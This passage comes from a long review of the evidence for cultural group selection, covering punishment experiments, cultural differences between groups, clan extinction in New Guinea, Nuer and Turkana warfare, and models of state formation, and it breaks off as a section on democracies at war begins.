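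These results support part of the 1992 model. Groups with identical rules and payoffs settled at contributing between 29% and 90% of what they had, and the power to punish widened the gap between cities. But the results don't show groups enforcing a norm against contributing. Much of the antisocial punishment looks like feuding. If so, punishment can cause disorder as well as reduce it. Whether a group has agreed on whom to punish therefore matters a great deal to the claim that norm-bound groups win.

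### Whether people punish for the norm or for themselves

Krasnow, Cosmides and colleagues (2012), in *What Are Punishment and Reputation for?*, tested the prediction that people punish on behalf of a norm. Participants learned how their partners had behaved and could pay to punish them. If punishment exists to protect the group, participants should have punished cheats whether or not they were at risk themselves. According to UC Santa Barbara, where the researchers worked, participants instead punished mainly when the cheat might mistreat them again, and rarely spent money on reforming people who threatened only others. They also directed their later cooperation toward the cheats they had punished, as if they expected the punishment to have worked.

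People do sometimes pay to punish a stranger for mistreating another stranger. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Under the Hood of Third-Party Punishment Reveals Design for Personal Benefit*, explain this as deterrence too. Our ancestors lived among people they met every day, so someone who cheated a neighbour might well cheat them next. In the experiment, participants who didn't know how the offender would treat them inferred it from how he treated others, and punished accordingly. Participants who did know based their punishment on that knowledge instead.

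*Do humans really punish altruistically* (2013) raises a further doubt by listing five flaws in the standard experiment. In a version without them, victims of unfairness punished but witnesses did not. In other experiments, however, people have paid for secret punishments, which can't deter anyone because the offender would never learn of them. The debate continues, and *Children's Third-Party Punishment Reveals a Genuine Concern for Fairness and Justice* (2026) argues that children who punish as third parties do care about fairness and justice.

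The evidence favours self-interest as the main motive for punishing people who break norms, at least in the laboratory. This is a problem for the theory because people who punish only when they expect to benefit will let a rule that requires burning the harvest lapse, whereas people who punish every breach of every norm will enforce it. If most punishers are self-interested, groups will discard many bad rules themselves, leaving less for competition between groups to explain.

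### Punishment under rivalry

If competition between groups shaped our habit of punishing, people might punish free riders more when a rival group is present. Rebers and Koopmans tested this online with 122 Dutch students in groups of six. Each student had €2 to keep or contribute. Some groups played alone, while others competed in pairs for a €43.20 bonus, with the larger share going to the group that contributed more. In both cases, each contribution was worth €0.60 to every member of the contributor's group. After deciding once whether to contribute, students could pay €0.10 for every €0.30 they wanted to deduct from the earnings of others in their own group.

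Students whose group had a rival spent an average of €0.39 on punishing free riders, compared with €0.17 for students whose group played alone. Spending on punishing contributors hardly changed, ranging from €0.04 to €0.07. Defenders of group selection would welcome this result, because only the useful kind of punishment increased.

The effect is less certain than those averages suggest. In a simple test, chance alone would produce such a difference about 4% of the time, but this rises to about 7% when the analysis accounts for group members having seen the same behaviour. People also punished more when they expected their companions to do so, and this link was stronger in the groups with rivals. After accounting for this, rivalry had no significant effect of its own. It seems to have worked mainly by making people more responsive to what they expected the rest of their group to do. Rebers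 and Koopmans acknowledge that their results also fit theories based on individual advantage.

Rivalry had a large effect on contributions in a pilot without punishment, where 70% of players contributed when they had a rival and fewer than 40% did otherwise. In the main experiment, where a punishment stage followed, the figures were 53% and about 41%, not a significant difference. Because the contest's bonus was fixed, a contribution only took money from the other group. Each player ended up with €3.60 if all twelve contributed and €5.60 if none did. Students who punished free riders were therefore helping their own group in a contest that reduced the two groups' combined earnings.

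### Rules that people design for themselves

In *Cultural group selection plays an essential role in explaining human cooperation* (2016), Richerson, Baldini and colleagues challenged their critics to explain human institutions without competition between groups. They accepted that kinship, reciprocity and reputation matter, but doubted that any existing alternative could fully account for cooperation in large societies organised by learned rules.

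Singh, Wrangham and Glowacki (2017), in *Self-Interest and the Design of Rules*, assume that people can tell, within limits, how others' behaviour affects them, prefer behaviour that benefits them, and use whatever power they have to enforce it. On these assumptions, rules reflect who has power and how far the interests of the powerful overlap with everyone else's. After settling a quarrel over a borrowed horse, for example, Cheyenne chiefs announced that nobody was to borrow horses without asking, and that anyone who tried to keep one would be whipped. They made the rule to solve a problem they had seen, and did not need to be defeated by a better-behaved tribe first.

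This account also explains rules that are bad for most members. Inca subjects owed labour that enriched the king and priests but also built towns and ran a postal service. Spanish rulers turned this duty into forced work in silver and mercury mines for a seventh of the adult men. The Spanish had less reason than the Inca to care whether the communities prospered. Differences in power also led to different rules among sailors. Merchant captains, whom the law allowed to use force, ran their ships as autocrats, while pirates owned their ships in common and shared power and plunder more equally.

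Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) gives the best-known example of a group keeping useful rules without a powerful ruler. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey were depleting their waters and fighting over the best places to fish. After about ten years of trial and error, they agreed on a list of fishing spots, drew lots for starting places and moved to the next spot each day, so that everyone got a turn at the good ones. A fisher whose turn it was had good reason to be there and to object if he found someone else's boat. The others supported him, usually by raising the matter in the coffee house and occasionally by making threats.

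The arrangement at Alanya largely removes the second-order free-rider problem, because the person harmed by an offence is the one who detects it. The fishers didn't need an instinct to defend norms, and no rival village was driving them out. Smith regards such cases as evidence against the view that groups are stuck with their rules until a better group replaces them. But Singh and colleagues chose their cases to illustrate a hypothesis, and a collection of successes can't be used to estimate how often people fail to agree on a useful rule. They also note that many societies keep poor institutions even when their leaders know of better ones.

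Boyd holds that competition between groups selects among stable arrangements and does not require self-sacrifice. This is a fair reply to the objection that selfish punishers refute the theory. The fishers of Alanya obey out of self-interest, as he would expect. His view is a weaker reply to Singh and colleagues, who ask where the useful arrangements come from. If groups arrive at their rules largely by chance, competition has to do nearly all the sorting of good rules from bad, whereas if people design rules to benefit themselves, many groups will have fairly good ones before they compete.

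Both accounts can be right about the same rule at different times, as in two cases where self-interest produced the rules and their success helped to spread them. Ostrom describes groundwater users in California who negotiated limits on pumping without pressure from rival groups, and neighbouring districts later adapted their system. In ancient China, the statesman Shang Yang reformed the state of Qin partly to weaken the old aristocracy, and the reforms also mobilised the resources Qin used to conquer its neighbours.

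Self-interest can also block the process. Singh and colleagues cite Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's argument that Tsar Nicholas I of Russia resisted factories and railways because he feared that workers gathered in cities would organise against him. He had seen a better arrangement through competition with other states, but he had the power to refuse it. Such rulers may keep their rules until the state fails. In Sierra Leone, two successive prime ministers raised taxes so high that they discouraged production, and one replaced the army with paramilitary units loyal to himself. When rebels crossed the border from Liberia in 1991, the state could not resist them.

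## Whether human groups stay different enough to be selected

People marry outside their group, flee famines and take captives, so neighbouring groups constantly exchange members. In the example of the two groups of 100, swapping one member in ten pushed F_ST below the threshold within two generations. Whether competition can select between groups therefore depends on how well their customs stay distinct despite this mixing.

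### Why customs can outlast migration

Suppose two groups of equal size start out completely different in one gene and one custom, and swap a tenth of their members each generation. The genetic difference between them shrinks by a fifth per generation, so after ten generations F_ST for the gene has fallen from 1 to about 0.01. If nine in ten newcomers drop the custom they grew up with and copy one of their hosts, the effect on the custom is the same as swapping one member in a hundred, and its F_ST is still about 0.67 after ten generations.

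Marriage often works like this. Among the herding peoples of northern Kenya, a woman takes on her husband's clan and ethnic identity once he has paid bride price. The science writer Razib Khan points out in *Unitary mindfulness in collective action* that when women marry into a dominant culture, their children may take their language and values entirely from their fathers, although half their genes come from their mothers.

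Defeat can have the same effect on a larger scale. If victors routinely absorb the losers and teach them the victors' customs, neighbouring peoples remain genetically alike but culturally distinct. *Prosociality in large human groups more* (2009) concludes that selection on culture can therefore be "powerful precisely when genetic selection at the group level is weakest".

Newcomers may copy their hosts to avoid punishment or out of conformity, although the laboratory evidence for blind conformity is weak. *Integrating evolutionary theory and social–ecological systems research to address the sustainability challenges* credits such copying with helping to keep cultures distinct. Newcomers may also copy their hosts because many rules benefit a person only if others keep them too. *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* gives the example of a people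 who forbid stealing livestock from anyone who keeps the same rule, and another people who forbid stealing only from relatives. The first rule is better for a people as a whole. But a herder in the second group who adopts it alone gives up what he could steal, while his neighbours still take his animals. To benefit from the rule, he would have to move to the first group, or most of his own people would have to adopt it together.

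Accent, dress and ritual also affect whom people learn from. In their 2016 defence of cultural group selection, Richerson and colleagues cite experiments in which preschool children preferred to learn from people who shared their accent, and one-year-olds copied the food choices of adults who spoke their own language. If adults keep some of this preference, a foreigner's habits will spread slowly even when she settles nearby.

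Institutions are especially hard to borrow because one person can't test them alone, as a farmer can test a neighbour's seed on a strip of land. A court works only once enough people accept its rulings, and even the people who run it may understand only their own part. According to the economic historian Avner Greif, when medieval Genoa's merchants became too busy to keep track of one another's reputations, they turned to a kind of formal law they already knew, modelled on the Roman law that the Church had preserved, rather than inventing a new system.

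These obstacles help the theory because a rule that outsiders can't easily copy stays distinctive for longer, but they also hurt it because copying does less to spread the rule.

### How much neighbouring countries differ

In *Culture rather than genes provides greater scope for the evolution of large-scale human prosociality* (2009), Adrian Bell, Peter Richerson and Richard McElreath compared cultural and genetic differences between groups. Their cultural data came from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their attitudes and beliefs. They treated each country as a group, calculated F_ST between neighbouring countries, and compared the results with published genetic figures. They chose neighbours because distant countries may differ greatly but rarely compete for the same land or people.

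The median cultural F_ST was more than ten times the genetic one. Bell and his co-authors' threshold for cooperation is that the group's gain from having more altruists, divided by the cost to the individual altruist, must exceed (1 − F_ST)/F_ST. Khan calculated from the medians that this ratio must exceed 14.15 for culture and 311.5 for genes, which implies F_ST values of about 0.066 and 0.0032. Because the group's gain is measured after subtracting the altruist's own cost, the multiples are slightly higher under the earlier threshold, *b* × F_ST > *c*. There, the benefit must be about 15 times the cost for a cultural trait and about 312 times for a genetic one.

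Few sacrifices produce a benefit fifteen times the loss to the person making them, so cultural variation on this scale would not by itself support much altruism. Cultural variation matters far more when combined with enforcement. If a fine cancels nine tenths of the advantage of free riding, the benefit needs to be only about one and a half times the loss when F_ST is 0.066, leaving aside the burden on the enforcers. With the same fine and the genetic F_ST, the benefit would still have to be about 31 times the loss.

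Modern countries may be poor guides to the distant past. Samuel Bowles, who has argued that genetic group selection shaped human altruism, used a genetic F_ST of 0.076 for ancestral populations. At that value, genetic differences between groups would favour cooperation about as much as cultural differences do in the survey data. Bell and his co-authors conceded that small Pleistocene populations would have drifted further apart genetically than modern nations, but doubted that their F_ST reached 0.076. A later genetic study of 27 adjacent ethnic groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo found no value above 0.002. The cultural figure for the Pleistocene is also a guess, because there are no survey data from that period.

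Richerson and colleagues extended the comparison in 2016 to political, ethnic, religious and regional groups, using sources such as the AfroBarometer and the Scottish Health Survey. They chose questions about things that might affect a group's performance, such as attitudes to immigration, state control of the economy and strict religious codes. Cultural F_ST was consistently above 0.01, and for some traits above 0.6. Differences at the lower end of this range matter most, because raising F_ST from 0.01 to 0.05 cuts the required benefit from 100 times the cost to 20 times, whereas raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 only cuts it from 2 times to about 1.7. However, some of their figures depend on just one or two questions, and groups that disagree sharply about a religious code may not differ as much in how they treat free riders.

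The amount of variation between groups also depends on which groups are compared. Economists who sorted World Values Survey respondents by ethnicity found that only 1–2% of the variation in cultural norms lay between ethnic groups, although ethnic groups are a standard example in the theory. At those values, the benefit to the group would have to be 50 to 100 times the loss to the individual. National schools, media and laws may have made ethnic groups within a country more alike, which would suggest that differences between groups don't always survive close contact.

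Beheim and Bell warn about comparing such numbers, because F_ST between two groups can't be high for a trait that is very rare or very common. If one person in ten follows a custom, and all of them live in one of two equally sized groups, F_ST is only 0.11. A low value may therefore reflect the custom's rarity rather than mixing between the groups.

### Four herding peoples in Kenya

In *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, Carla Handley and Sarah Mathew tested whether people's willingness to cooperate follows these cultural differences. They studied the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana, who herd livestock in the dry north of Kenya and compete for pasture and water, sometimes in deadly raids. If competition between culturally different groups has shaped norms of cooperation, people should help those who share their culture and feel less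 obliged to help others.

The sample covered nine clans and, among the Turkana, three territorial sections. To measure culture, Handley and Mathew asked 759 people whether they agreed with 49 statements about norms on subjects such as raiding, punishment, family life and helping. To measure cooperation, they told participants 16 short stories in which someone could help or harm a stranger, for example by sharing a well or stealing his animals, and asked whether what the person did was right. The stranger belonged to the same clan in some versions and to another clan or another people in others. Each participant heard only one version.

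The four peoples differed from one another far more than clans or territorial sections did within a people.

| Comparison | F_ST | Benefit needed, as a multiple of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Genes, neighbouring countries (median) | 0.0032 | 312 |
| Norms, clans or sections of one Kenyan people | 0.002–0.058 | 17–500 |
| Survey answers, neighbouring countries (median) | 0.066 | 15 |
| Norms, different Kenyan peoples | 0.087–0.215 | 5–11 |

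Approval of cooperation fell as cultural distance rose. An increase in F_ST from 0.05 to 0.15 nearly halved the predicted chance that a participant would endorse cooperating. Geographic distance had no significant effect once the analysis included cultural distance. When Handley and Mathew split the 49 norms by subject, differences in raiding norms predicted cooperation much better than differences in any other kind. They take this as a sign that competition shaped the norms, since raids determine who gets the cattle and grazing land.

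How far participants' goodwill extended also depended on the story. They were most willing to share relief food with a hungry woman and to help an injured man reach hospital, and the stranger's group mattered least in these cases. They were most reluctant to let a stranger sell their cow in town and bring back the money. The Borana, whom Islam has strongly influenced, were the most generous toward other peoples. This could mean that religious communities, which are larger than any of these peoples, also compete.

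The test drew on 759 interviews, but it assigned the same F_ST to everyone who heard about a stranger from another, unnamed people. That value was the average of all six pairings of the four peoples. The result therefore mainly shows that interviewees favour strangers from their own people over outsiders. It can't show whether the Turkana, for example, treat strangers from a culturally close people better than those from a distant one.

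The one pair of peoples that the study tested separately did not fit the pattern. Rendille participants endorsed cooperation with the Samburu more often than with another Rendille clan, although they were culturally closer to the other clan. The Rendille are few and militarily weak, and they depend on good relations with the larger Samburu. Handley and Mathew suggest that elders may have deliberately worked out this norm through discussion, which is how Singh and colleagues think people make many of their rules.

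The study also covers only one point in time, so it did not observe groups with better norms growing while their neighbours declined. The case for past selection therefore depends on ruling out other reasons for favouring one's own group. Handley and Mathew consider three. One is that people simply helped those they were likely to know, in which case geographic distance should have mattered. This is a weak test, because geographic and cultural distance were so highly correlated (0.93) that their effects are hard to separate. Another is that people only wanted partners who played by the same rules. That would have given them no reason to make sacrifices, yet the stories required people to make a sacrifice to help someone or to pass up a chance to steal.

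The third alternative is that people design norms in their own interest, but Handley and Mathew have evidence against it. In one Turkana area, cattle raids cause half of all deaths among adult men. Herders know this, and elders sometimes try to negotiate peace, but the norms still encourage raids on other peoples while discouraging them against nearly a million fellow Turkana. If people could easily design useful norms, they should have ended the raids. A defender of self-interested design might answer that the men who win cattle have less reason to want peace, and that no authority over both peoples exists to enforce a treaty. Both explanations fit what the study found. Handley and Mathew say that their data can't separate selection on today's norms from the effects of a psychology that earlier selection produced.

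Beheim and Bell accept the Kenyan result but think it may be specific to peoples who often fight. Where neighbours mostly trade for things they lack, or help each other through local disasters, norms of generosity toward outsiders might spread instead. They predict that a suitable study could find people who prefer partners unlike themselves.

### Custom, ecology or distance

People can approve of a norm in a survey and still break it, but experiments with real stakes suggest that the differences between groups extend to behaviour. Richerson and colleagues describe a Tanzanian village where Sukuma and Pimbwe people live side by side. Both played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. The Sukuma made some of the highest average offers ever recorded, while the Pimbwe offered little. The Sukuma also have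 an elaborate system of village government that the Pimbwe lack. Because the two peoples share a village, differences in climate or terrain can't easily explain the gap.

Elsewhere, though, behaviour differs just as much between groups that share a culture. Shakti Lamba and Ruth Mace, in *Demography and ecology drive variation in cooperation across human populations* (2011), studied 16 villages of a single people, the Pahari Korwa of India. They measured cooperation with a game played for money and a more natural test in which people decided how much salt to take from a shared supply. Cooperation varied about as much among these villages as earlier research had found among entire societies. Part of the variation was correlated with circumstances such as village size and the number of adult sisters a person had living there.

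This is a serious problem for studies that sample one village per society and treat the result as that society's norm. It is also a problem for the theory. If people cooperate because their village is small, a village that grows after a victory will lose the behaviour that helped it win. Mace and Antonio Silva argued in a 2016 commentary that no case yet met all the assumptions of cultural group selection and ruled out other explanations.

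Some evidence does favour inheritance over ecology. Richerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 47 cultural traits in 277 African societies, which compared how closely each trait followed a society's language family, its neighbours and its vegetation. Family and kinship traits strongly followed language family, as they should if people learn them from their elders and carry them when they move. Vegetation had its strongest effect on economic traits. Ecology may therefore explain how people make a living better than it explains whom they may marry. The study did not measure everyday cooperation, which Lamba and Mace found so changeable.

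Critics also object that F_ST can be high where no boundary exists. In a long valley, for example, the share of people who keep a certain custom might rise evenly from zero at one end to 100% at the other. If a researcher divides the valley at its midpoint, the custom will be kept by 25% of people on one side and 75% on the other. F_ST is then 0.25, higher than between any two of the Kenyan peoples, yet adjacent villages across the line are almost identical. If two of these villages fought, the outcome would hardly affect how common the custom was.

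In 2013, Robert Ross, Simon Greenhill and Quentin Atkinson used 700 versions of one folktale from 31 European populations to separate the effects of cultural boundaries from gradual change over distance. Distance and ethnic or linguistic boundaries each had an independent effect on how the tale varied, and both effects were stronger for the folktale than for genes. Cultural boundaries are therefore real, but an F_ST that ignores distance will tend to exaggerate them. A folktale also doesn't help a group win wars, and it may spread more easily than a court or a system of fines.

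### Whether groups have to copy themselves

The psychologist Steven Pinker raises a more basic objection in *The False Allure of Group Selection* (2012). He argues that natural selection explains design because genes copy themselves accurately, mutate blindly and compete over many generations. Groups seldom do anything similar. When people say that monotheistic religions succeeded, they mean that these religions gained many followers and great influence, not that they produced more daughter religions than their rivals. The changes that made groups successful were also often deliberate. Pinker concludes that "selection", applied to groups, is only a loose metaphor for history.

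In a 2016 reply to their critics, Richerson and colleagues used Darwin's conditions to argue that selection among groups will occur if groups vary, pass on their differences, and those differences affect which groups succeed. Groups don't need to produce new groups for this to happen, because a group that doubles in size and teaches its children its existing rules also spreads those rules.

Some groups do reproduce more literally. In the laser industry, companies founded by former employees of an existing firm tend to inherit its capabilities.

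The second of Darwin's conditions can be tested over long periods. If people redesigned their societies freely whenever conditions changed, related peoples would soon have little in common. But researchers who used methods from biology to reconstruct family trees of languages found that social organisation often follows those trees. Among the Tupi peoples of South America, several kinds of cultural trait usually changed fewer than five times in ten thousand years. In Austronesian societies, which spread across the Pacific, political organisation generally became more complex one step at a time, but may sometimes have fallen several steps at once.

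This record is strong evidence that culture can be inherited, but it doesn't show that groups were selected. Richerson and colleagues acknowledge that descent with gradual change is necessary but not sufficient for their theory, because a tradition can persist for thousands of years without giving the people who follow it any advantage.

Pinker's point about deliberate change is harder to dismiss, because people such as the fishers of Alanya have designed useful rules without pressure from a rival group.

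## Conquest and displacement

People can redesign their own rules, but in Darwin's account war determines which ones prevail. Yet even a complete victory may not spread the victors' customs. The Mongols finished conquering Persia in the 1250s, and by the end of the century their rulers there had converted to Islam, the religion of many of the people they had defeated.

### What happens to the losers

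Victors rarely kill everyone in a defeated group. *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective* (Zhang and Mace, 2021) describes how such a group may cease to exist as a unit while its survivors quickly join the winners. Some join through marriage or by choice, and others are forced to. The Comanche of the North American plains took slaves who, with their children, became Comanche within one or two generations.

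Like migrants, defeated people who are absorbed into the victors' group bring their genes but may give up their customs. Smith therefore separates the success of a custom from the reproductive success of the people who practise it. The two coincide when victors kill the losers, but when victors absorb them, the victors' custom spreads even though the losers may have as many children as anyone else.

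Customs ought to matter in war because fighting creates an unusually hard free-rider problem. When a raid secures pasture for everyone, the man who stayed at home benefits without having taken any risk. *Intergroup conflict* points out that members hold back when a group shares the spoils regardless of who fought, which makes the group more likely to lose. A group whose rules prevent this should have an advantage. But numbers, stored food, better weapons and resistance to disease also win wars, and well-organised groups often have several of these.

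### How often groups disappear

In *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?* (1995), Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson asked whether defeat destroys groups often enough to spread a custom. They searched ethnographers' reports on New Guinea, where many peoples were still fighting, or remembered fighting, when anthropologists arrived. Five studies had enough detail to estimate how often groups vanished.

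In *The New Guinea Puzzle*, Turchin reports that 18% of clans among the Mae Enga of the highlands disappeared per 25-year generation. Across the New Guinea peoples with such records, he gives a range of 1.6% to 31.3% and a median of 16.7%. Zhang and Mace cite a lower rate from the same study, 10% per 25 years. Typically, a clan disappeared after it lost a war with a neighbour and most of its members scattered to other clans where they had relatives.

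From these rates, Soltis and his co-authors estimated that a custom that benefits groups would need 500 to 1,000 years to spread to most groups in a region. A simplified calculation gives similar figures. Suppose a tenth of clans start with a rule that fully protects them from extinction, and that surviving clans all split equally often to fill vacant land. If 16.7% of the unprotected clans vanish each generation, the rule reaches nine tenths of clans after about 600 years. If 10% vanish, it takes about 1,040 years. A rule that only halves the risk, from 20% to 10%, takes about 930 years.

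The estimate assumes that some clans survive because of the rule. In *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2003) concede that the New Guinea reports contain little information about which customs the fighting might have favoured. The study therefore shows that clans disappeared fast enough for selection to work on customs, but not that selection actually did so. A clan may have lost because it was small, or because its neighbours had better land and more allies.

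Another problem, according to Turchin, is that the groups that vanished were too small. New Guinea has more than 1,000 languages, so whole peoples rarely wiped one another out, although clans often did. Most fighting was between clans that spoke the same language and presumably shared many of the same rules. If New Guinea resembled northern Kenya, where norms differed far less within a people than between peoples, groups disappeared most often in conflicts with groups whose rules were similar to their own.

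Turchin attributes this to terrain. Mountains and dense forest made it hard to conquer anyone but a near neighbour, so no large society emerged even though an estimated 35% of Mae Enga men died of causes related to war. On the open Eurasian steppe, Iranian-speaking peoples, then Turkic and Mongolic nomads and finally Russians each spread across huge distances and displaced earlier languages. But language is an imperfect guide to rules, because a people can adopt a neighbour's court or marriage law and still speak its own language. If New Guinea's peoples did so, their customs spread more widely than their languages.

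### A marriage payment that made tribes larger

Researchers can at least name the custom in the case of the Nuer and the Dinka, cattle-keeping peoples of what is now South Sudan. During the nineteenth century, the Nuer roughly quadrupled their territory, mostly by taking Dinka land, before colonial rule halted them. The two peoples were closely related, herded the same animals in similar country and had similar weapons, so technology is unlikely to explain the expansion.

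In *The Nuer Conquest* (1985), the anthropologist Raymond Kelly traced the Nuer's expansion to bridewealth, the cattle that a groom's family gives to the bride's. Nuer families had to give cattle to more of the bride's relatives than Dinka families did, so they needed larger herds and more pasture. Richerson and colleagues emphasise that these customs also held together larger tribes, which could put more men into a fight.

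If Kelly is right, a norm produced the Nuer's larger forces, so size and norms are not rival explanations. Comparing only Nuer and Dinka forces of equal size would hide the advantage the custom gave the Nuer. But the custom is very different from the virtues Darwin listed. Nobody seems to have adopted it to win wars, and it helped the Nuer partly by giving them a reason to take their neighbours' land.

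Other scholars explain the conquest differently. Marshall Sahlins argued in 1961 that the Nuer won because lineages that quarrelled with each other would unite against a more distant opponent. He thought this kinship system developed among peoples who moved into occupied land, and that the Dinka, who had settled mostly empty land, had less need of it. If so, conflict helped create the institution, and the institution can't fully explain the conflict. In the 1970s, several anthropologists pointed instead to ecology and population pressure. The historian Douglas Johnson has stressed the floods that drove people toward higher ground, and the marriages and alliances between Nuer and Dinka that a simple story of conquest leaves out.

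Many Dinka became Nuer, and E. E. Evans-Pritchard, who studied the Nuer in the 1930s, thought that people of Dinka descent made up at least half of most Nuer tribes. Assimilation of this kind spreads customs without spreading genes. Because every Dinka whom the Nuer adopted added to their numbers, readiness to take in outsiders may have contributed as much to the expansion as bridewealth did. The Nuer expansion is still the best evidence that a particular custom can help one people displace another, but it is a single case, and historians disagree about its cause.

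### How the Turkana raise an army without a state

The Turkana have no chief or government that can conscript men, yet their raiding parties average 315 warriors and sometimes reach a thousand. In *Punishment sustains large-scale cooperation in prestate warfare* (2011), Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd studied 88 recent raids to learn why men take part. Most warriors in a party were neither close relatives nor in daily contact, so kinship and personal reciprocity couldn't account for their cooperation. Warriors faced a substantial risk of death, while much of the benefit went to the whole community.

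Some men deserted on the way or held back in battle. Their communities punished them, sometimes with a collective beating. In *How the second-order free rider problem is solved in a small-scale society*, Mathew (2017) examined how the Turkana get people to do the punishing. In her experiments, she told people stories about someone who had failed to punish an offender, or who had punished irresponsibly, and they disapproved of both. The Turkana are roughly like the moralists of Boyd and Richerson's 1992 model, but they also restrain their punishers. This restraint may prevent the kind of feuding that spoiled cooperation in some of the sixteen cities.

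Turkana who heard stories about warriors raiding another ethnic group judged the warriors very favourably, but they strongly condemned warriors who raided another Turkana territory, even though their own territory would have shared in the spoils either way. The rule against internal raids seems effective, since fights with other Turkana cause only about 1% of deaths among Turkana men, far fewer than raids between peoples do. Defenders of cultural group selection see this pattern as strong support for their theory, because the rule helps the Turkana as a whole at the expense of each territory.

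Men also fight for reasons other than punishment. *Intergroup conflict* cites another study by Mathew, in which Turkana recruiters promised reluctant men an attractive share of the captured livestock. In many other small societies, according to *When cooperation begets cooperation*, men join a raid freely and may drop out before it starts. A few eager men do much of the fighting. Among 137 Yanomamo men in Venezuela who had taken part in a killing, 60% had done so only once, but a small group had taken part in more than ten. Those raids were usually small surprise attacks. Private rewards and a few bold men may be enough to launch an ambush but not to keep hundreds of warriors together under fire.

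Mathew collected the data during 9.5 months of fieldwork between 2008 and 2010, according to the study's Supporting Information, from men she recruited in a town near the ethnic border. The data are good evidence that an egalitarian society can enforce courage among hundreds of people. But the study did not compare peoples who punish cowards with peoples who do not, or record which of them gained territory. Neighbouring peoples raid for cattle in a similar way. If they also punish cowards, the rule keeps every people able to compete but gives none of them an advantage, and all of them lose men in the fighting.

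### War before farming

If competition in war shaped human cooperation over a long period, wars must have been common well before there were states or herds of cattle. In *Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?*, Samuel Bowles (2009) combined skeletal evidence from 15 archaeological sites with reports on eight foraging peoples and estimated that warfare caused about 14% of deaths on average. He then used this figure in a model where groups with more altruists were more likely to win. In the model, deaths from war were frequent enough for altruism to spread even when it considerably reduced the altruist's own chances of surviving and reproducing. In related models, hostility to outsiders evolves alongside altruism.

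Critics dispute both parts of the data. Archaeologists tend to write about cemeteries with unusual numbers of wounds, so a sample of published sites probably exaggerates how common violence was. They also can't tell from a spear point in a skeleton whether the killer was an enemy, a rival in love or an executioner from the victim's own group. As for the data on living peoples, the anthropologist Douglas Fry objected that many of the Ache of Paraguay whom Bowles counted as war dead were killed by settlers, not by other foragers.

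Fry and Patrik Söderberg (2013) compiled all the reported killings they could find for 21 mobile foraging societies, 148 in total. In more than half, the killer acted alone. Almost two thirds of the deaths resulted from accidents, family disputes, executions within the group or personal motives such as jealousy. Nearly half of the killings occurred among the Tiwi, an Australian people. These findings weaken the claim that war was a constant feature of foraging life. However, reports from recent centuries may also be a poor guide to earlier foragers, because colonial governments suppressed fighting and many surviving foragers lived on land that few others wanted.

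Even an accurate death rate would show how often groups fought but not why some won. Bowles assumed that altruists make a group stronger. His model also concerns genes, so it requires the large genetic differences between ancestral groups that Bell, Richerson and McElreath doubted. A cultural version would require fewer deaths, because a clan's customs can disappear when its members scatter, even if nearly all survive. But foragers left little evidence of their customs, so nobody can check whether the groups that lasted had better rules.

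### Farming, horses and disease

The evidence that some societies displaced others is much clearer for later periods, and much of it points to causes other than norms. Farming feeds more people per square kilometre than foraging does and produces grain that can support an army. Zhang and Mace report that farmers of West African origin almost completely replaced the earlier inhabitants of what is now Malawi. People in Early Bronze Age Germany derived up to 75% of their ancestry from Yamnaya herders, who had migrated from the steppe, probably with the help of horses. In northern China, farming populations declined after about 2000 BCE, probably because of competition with expanding herders and the spread of plague.

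Disease may be the most serious confound, because it can make a group win regardless of how its members treat one another. European conquerors in the Americas brought smallpox and other infections to which local people had no immunity. The epidemics killed large numbers of people in well-organised and poorly organised societies alike. Crediting the conquerors' institutions for the result would repeat the mistake in the earlier hurricane example.

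Social rules probably contributed in some cases. Between 4,000 and 5,000 years ago, the Pama–Nyungan languages spread across much of Australia without farming. Zhang and Mace describe one explanation that combines new and better tools with customs such as marriage outside one's own group and rituals that brought several groups together. These customs would have allowed the newcomers to absorb other foragers instead of replacing them. But the language record cannot separate the contribution of the tools from that of the rituals.

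Turchin and three colleagues (2013) tried to combine war, technology and institutions in one model in *War, Space, and the Evolution of Old World Complex Societies*. They divided Africa and Eurasia into 100-kilometre squares and placed a community in each square where people farmed. Communities could acquire institutions that help large societies hold together, but these were burdensome and more easily lost than gained. States attacked neighbouring squares, and a victor could impose its institutions on the land it took. Mountains protected defenders. Military technologies such as chariots and cavalry started near the steppe and spread outward, intensifying war wherever they arrived.

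The simulation ran from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE, and its map of large states explained 65% of the variation in the historical map. Without the spread of military technology it explained only 16%, which shows how much the model depends on horses and weapons. The overall result is impressive for a simple model and fits Turchin's account of New Guinea, where intense fighting stayed local. However, the researchers assumed that cohesive institutions help states win and then checked where large states appeared, without observing the institutions themselves.

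Currie, Turchin and colleagues (2020) tested related ideas statistically over the same 3,000 years. Large societies were more common near the steppe and where people had farmed for longer, but not where the land was naturally more productive. The researchers interpret a long history of farming as time for norms and institutions to develop, and closeness to the steppe as a measure of how intense war was. Both measures are indirect. People in a region with a longer history of farming have also had more time to increase their population and build roads and weapons.

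*Disentangling the Evolutionary Drivers of Social Complexity* (2022), by Turchin and a large team of historians, archaeologists and modellers, was a more direct test. The team used Seshat, a database that records the features of past societies century by century, to find which changes came before a society grew larger and more complex. They compared 17 possible causes in more than 100,000 combinations. The best explanation combined rising agricultural productivity with new military technology, above all cavalry and iron weapons in the first millennium BCE.

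Turchin's team think this supports the view that war drove the growth of states, and it does count against theories in which states grew mainly because they provided useful services to their people. But it is ambiguous evidence for the claim about norm-bound groups, because neither of the two leading causes is a norm, and the institutions of government were part of what the researchers were trying to explain. Cavalry might have favoured disciplined states by destroying disorganised ones, as Turchin believes, or it might have favoured whoever had the most horses, with large bureaucracies following because large conquests need administrators. To tell which, researchers would have to compare states with similar numbers and weapons but different rules.

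### Democracies at war

Modern wars come closer to allowing that comparison because their records of population, industry and armies are much better. Democracy is a useful test case because it subjects rulers to rules. A president who starts a war for glory and loses it can expect to lose office, whereas a dictator may use repression to stay in power after the same defeat.

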